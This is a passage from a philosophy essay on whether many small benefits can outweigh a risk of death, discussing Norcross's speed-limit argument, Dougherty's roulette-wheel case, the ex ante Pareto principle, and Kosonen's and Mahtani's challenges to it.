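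Dougherty tests the view with a giant roulette wheel that distributes antidotes at random to a billion poisoned people. You can load it with a billion vials that save everyone but leave their headaches, or with a billion minus one vials that also cure headaches. The second option kills exactly one person, but each person's risk is only one in a billion, so before the wheel spins that option is in everyone's interest. Dougherty thinks choosing it is plainly wrong. His example will not persuade readers who disagree, and he admits that some people who work on health policy come to see no difference between known and unknown victims.

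Norcross raises the issue of unknown victims in *Comparing Harms* by asking about speed limits. Most people do not think the American government has a duty to impose a national limit of 50 miles per hour, even though it would very probably save many lives and its main drawback would be inconvenience. Anyone who accepts the duty faces the same question about limits of 40 or 30, and about banning private cars. Marginal Revolution's *Headaches* (2006) makes a similar point about coal miners, some of whom die so that other people can have electricity. The speed limit is the better example because electricity also runs hospitals, which is more than a minor benefit.

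We cannot tell which victims of fast driving would have survived under a lower speed limit, and there may be no fact about which ones would have. Norcross argues that this makes no moral difference. He imagines a dictator who programs a computer to pick one of two condemned prisoners at random and spare him. The vice president unplugs the computer a minute before it picks, and both prisoners die. There is no fact about which prisoner the computer would have saved, but Norcross holds that unplugging it was as bad as killing one person.

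Norcross also rejects the reply that the deaths on the roads are only probable. Few people would think it much better to kill someone to relieve headaches if the killer used a revolver with 999 of its 1,000 chambers loaded. The victim would have a 0.1% chance of surviving, compared with the 0.7% chance that all five million people survive.

Although drivers, unlike a murder victim, could be said to have accepted the risk, children do not choose to travel by car, some people can't reach a shop or a doctor any other way, and exhaust fumes kill people who never go near a road. A reply based on the difference between killing and letting die, which does not depend on information, would have to claim that one killing is worse than any number of deaths that someone allows. Norcross points out that it would then be worse to kill one person than to let everyone, including that person, die.

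Someone might object that if the world is deterministic, everyday risks exist only in our beliefs, so a lift to the airport that ends safely was never really dangerous. Dougherty answers that blame depends on evidence. If it would be wrong to impose a real risk of a given size, a driver whose evidence indicated a risk of that size would still deserve blame, even if the trip was always going to end safely.

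### Worse for every person in prospect

The principle of *ex ante Pareto* supports Norcross's second premise better than scaling up does. According to this principle, an option is better overall if it is at least as good in prospect for everyone and better for some. Each of the five million people would rather take the risk than have the headache, and each is right about their own interests, so the risk is better in prospect for all of them. The principle therefore implies the second premise, whatever the shape of the value function. The function in the table violates the principle, since it ranks five million headaches above an option that all five million people have reason to prefer.

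Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, shows that the problem affects bounded value in general. She criticizes a view that ranks populations by their total wellbeing and ranks gambles by the average of a bounded function of that total. She argues that this view sometimes recommends options that are better for nobody and worse for some.

For example, a fair coin might decide what Alice and Bob receive. Under the bounded function used earlier, a total wellbeing of w has a value of 100w/(w + 9).

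| Option | Heads | Tails | Each person's average | Expected value overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1.1 each | 0 each | 0.55 | 9.8 |
| Safe | Alice 1, Bob 0 | Alice 0, Bob 1 | 0.50 | 10 |

Each person has an even chance of benefiting under either option, but the benefit is larger under Risky. Risky is therefore better for both of them, however cautious they are. The value function still ranks Safe higher, because Safe guarantees a total of 1, while Risky might leave a total of zero. In Kosonen's own version, the benefit under Risky is 1 instead of 1.1, so the options are equally good for each person, but Safe is still better overall.

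In another of her cases, the choice affects only Alice. She can have 1 for certain or take a fair coin flip that gives her 1.7 if she wins and 0.5 if she loses, and she assesses her prospects with the same bounded function. The gamble scores 10.6 and the sure amount 10, so she should gamble. But suppose many strangers will enjoy a total of 100 if the coin lands the way that would make her win, and nothing otherwise. Compared with taking the sure amount, winning would then add only about 0.05 to overall value, while losing would subtract 4.7. The function now ranks the sure amount higher, although the strangers get the same whichever she chooses. As with the Egyptology objection, the problem arises because the worth of one person's gain depends on how others fare.

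Kosonen proves that some such case must exist whenever overall value has both an upper and a lower limit, whatever attitude individuals take to their own risks. Her result is closely related to John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem that overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities if each person's good and the overall good both follow expected utility theory and ex ante Pareto holds. Under those conditions, benefits to different people must add linearly, although each person's own utility may still level off as their life gets longer or happier. For someone who accepts its premises, Harsanyi's theorem is a stronger argument for linear value across people than any argument from repeated bets.

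The main question is therefore whether to accept ex ante Pareto, and Dougherty's roulette wheel is a reason to doubt the principle. Loading the wheel with one vial too few improves everyone's prospects, so the principle ranks it as better. Anyone who thinks the one certain death makes it worse rejects the principle, and so has no reason to treat Kosonen's cases as objections to bounded value.

Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, raises a different doubt, this one about information. She argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we identify that person. Before the wheel spins, Smith has a one-in-a-billion chance of dying. But one of the billion people is also "the person who will get no vial", and under that description death is certain. Unless something determines which descriptions count, the ex ante Pareto principle gives inconsistent answers. *Frege's Puzzle and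 the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that rival descriptions of this kind are available in almost every choice between policies. A defender of the principle could require that we identify people by their ordinary names, but would have to explain why names matter more than other descriptions.

Other views besides bounded value conflict with the principle. Gustafsson (2022), in *Ex-ante prioritarianism violates sequential ex-ante pareto*, explains that prioritarians, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off, violate the principle if they apply that weight to final outcomes. If they apply the weight to each person's expected wellbeing instead, they violate the principle over a sequence of choices. Kosonen finds that ignoring very small probabilities, the main alternative to bounded value for people who want to avoid taking long shots, also leads to violations. So the principle gives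 no reason to prefer that alternative to bounded value.
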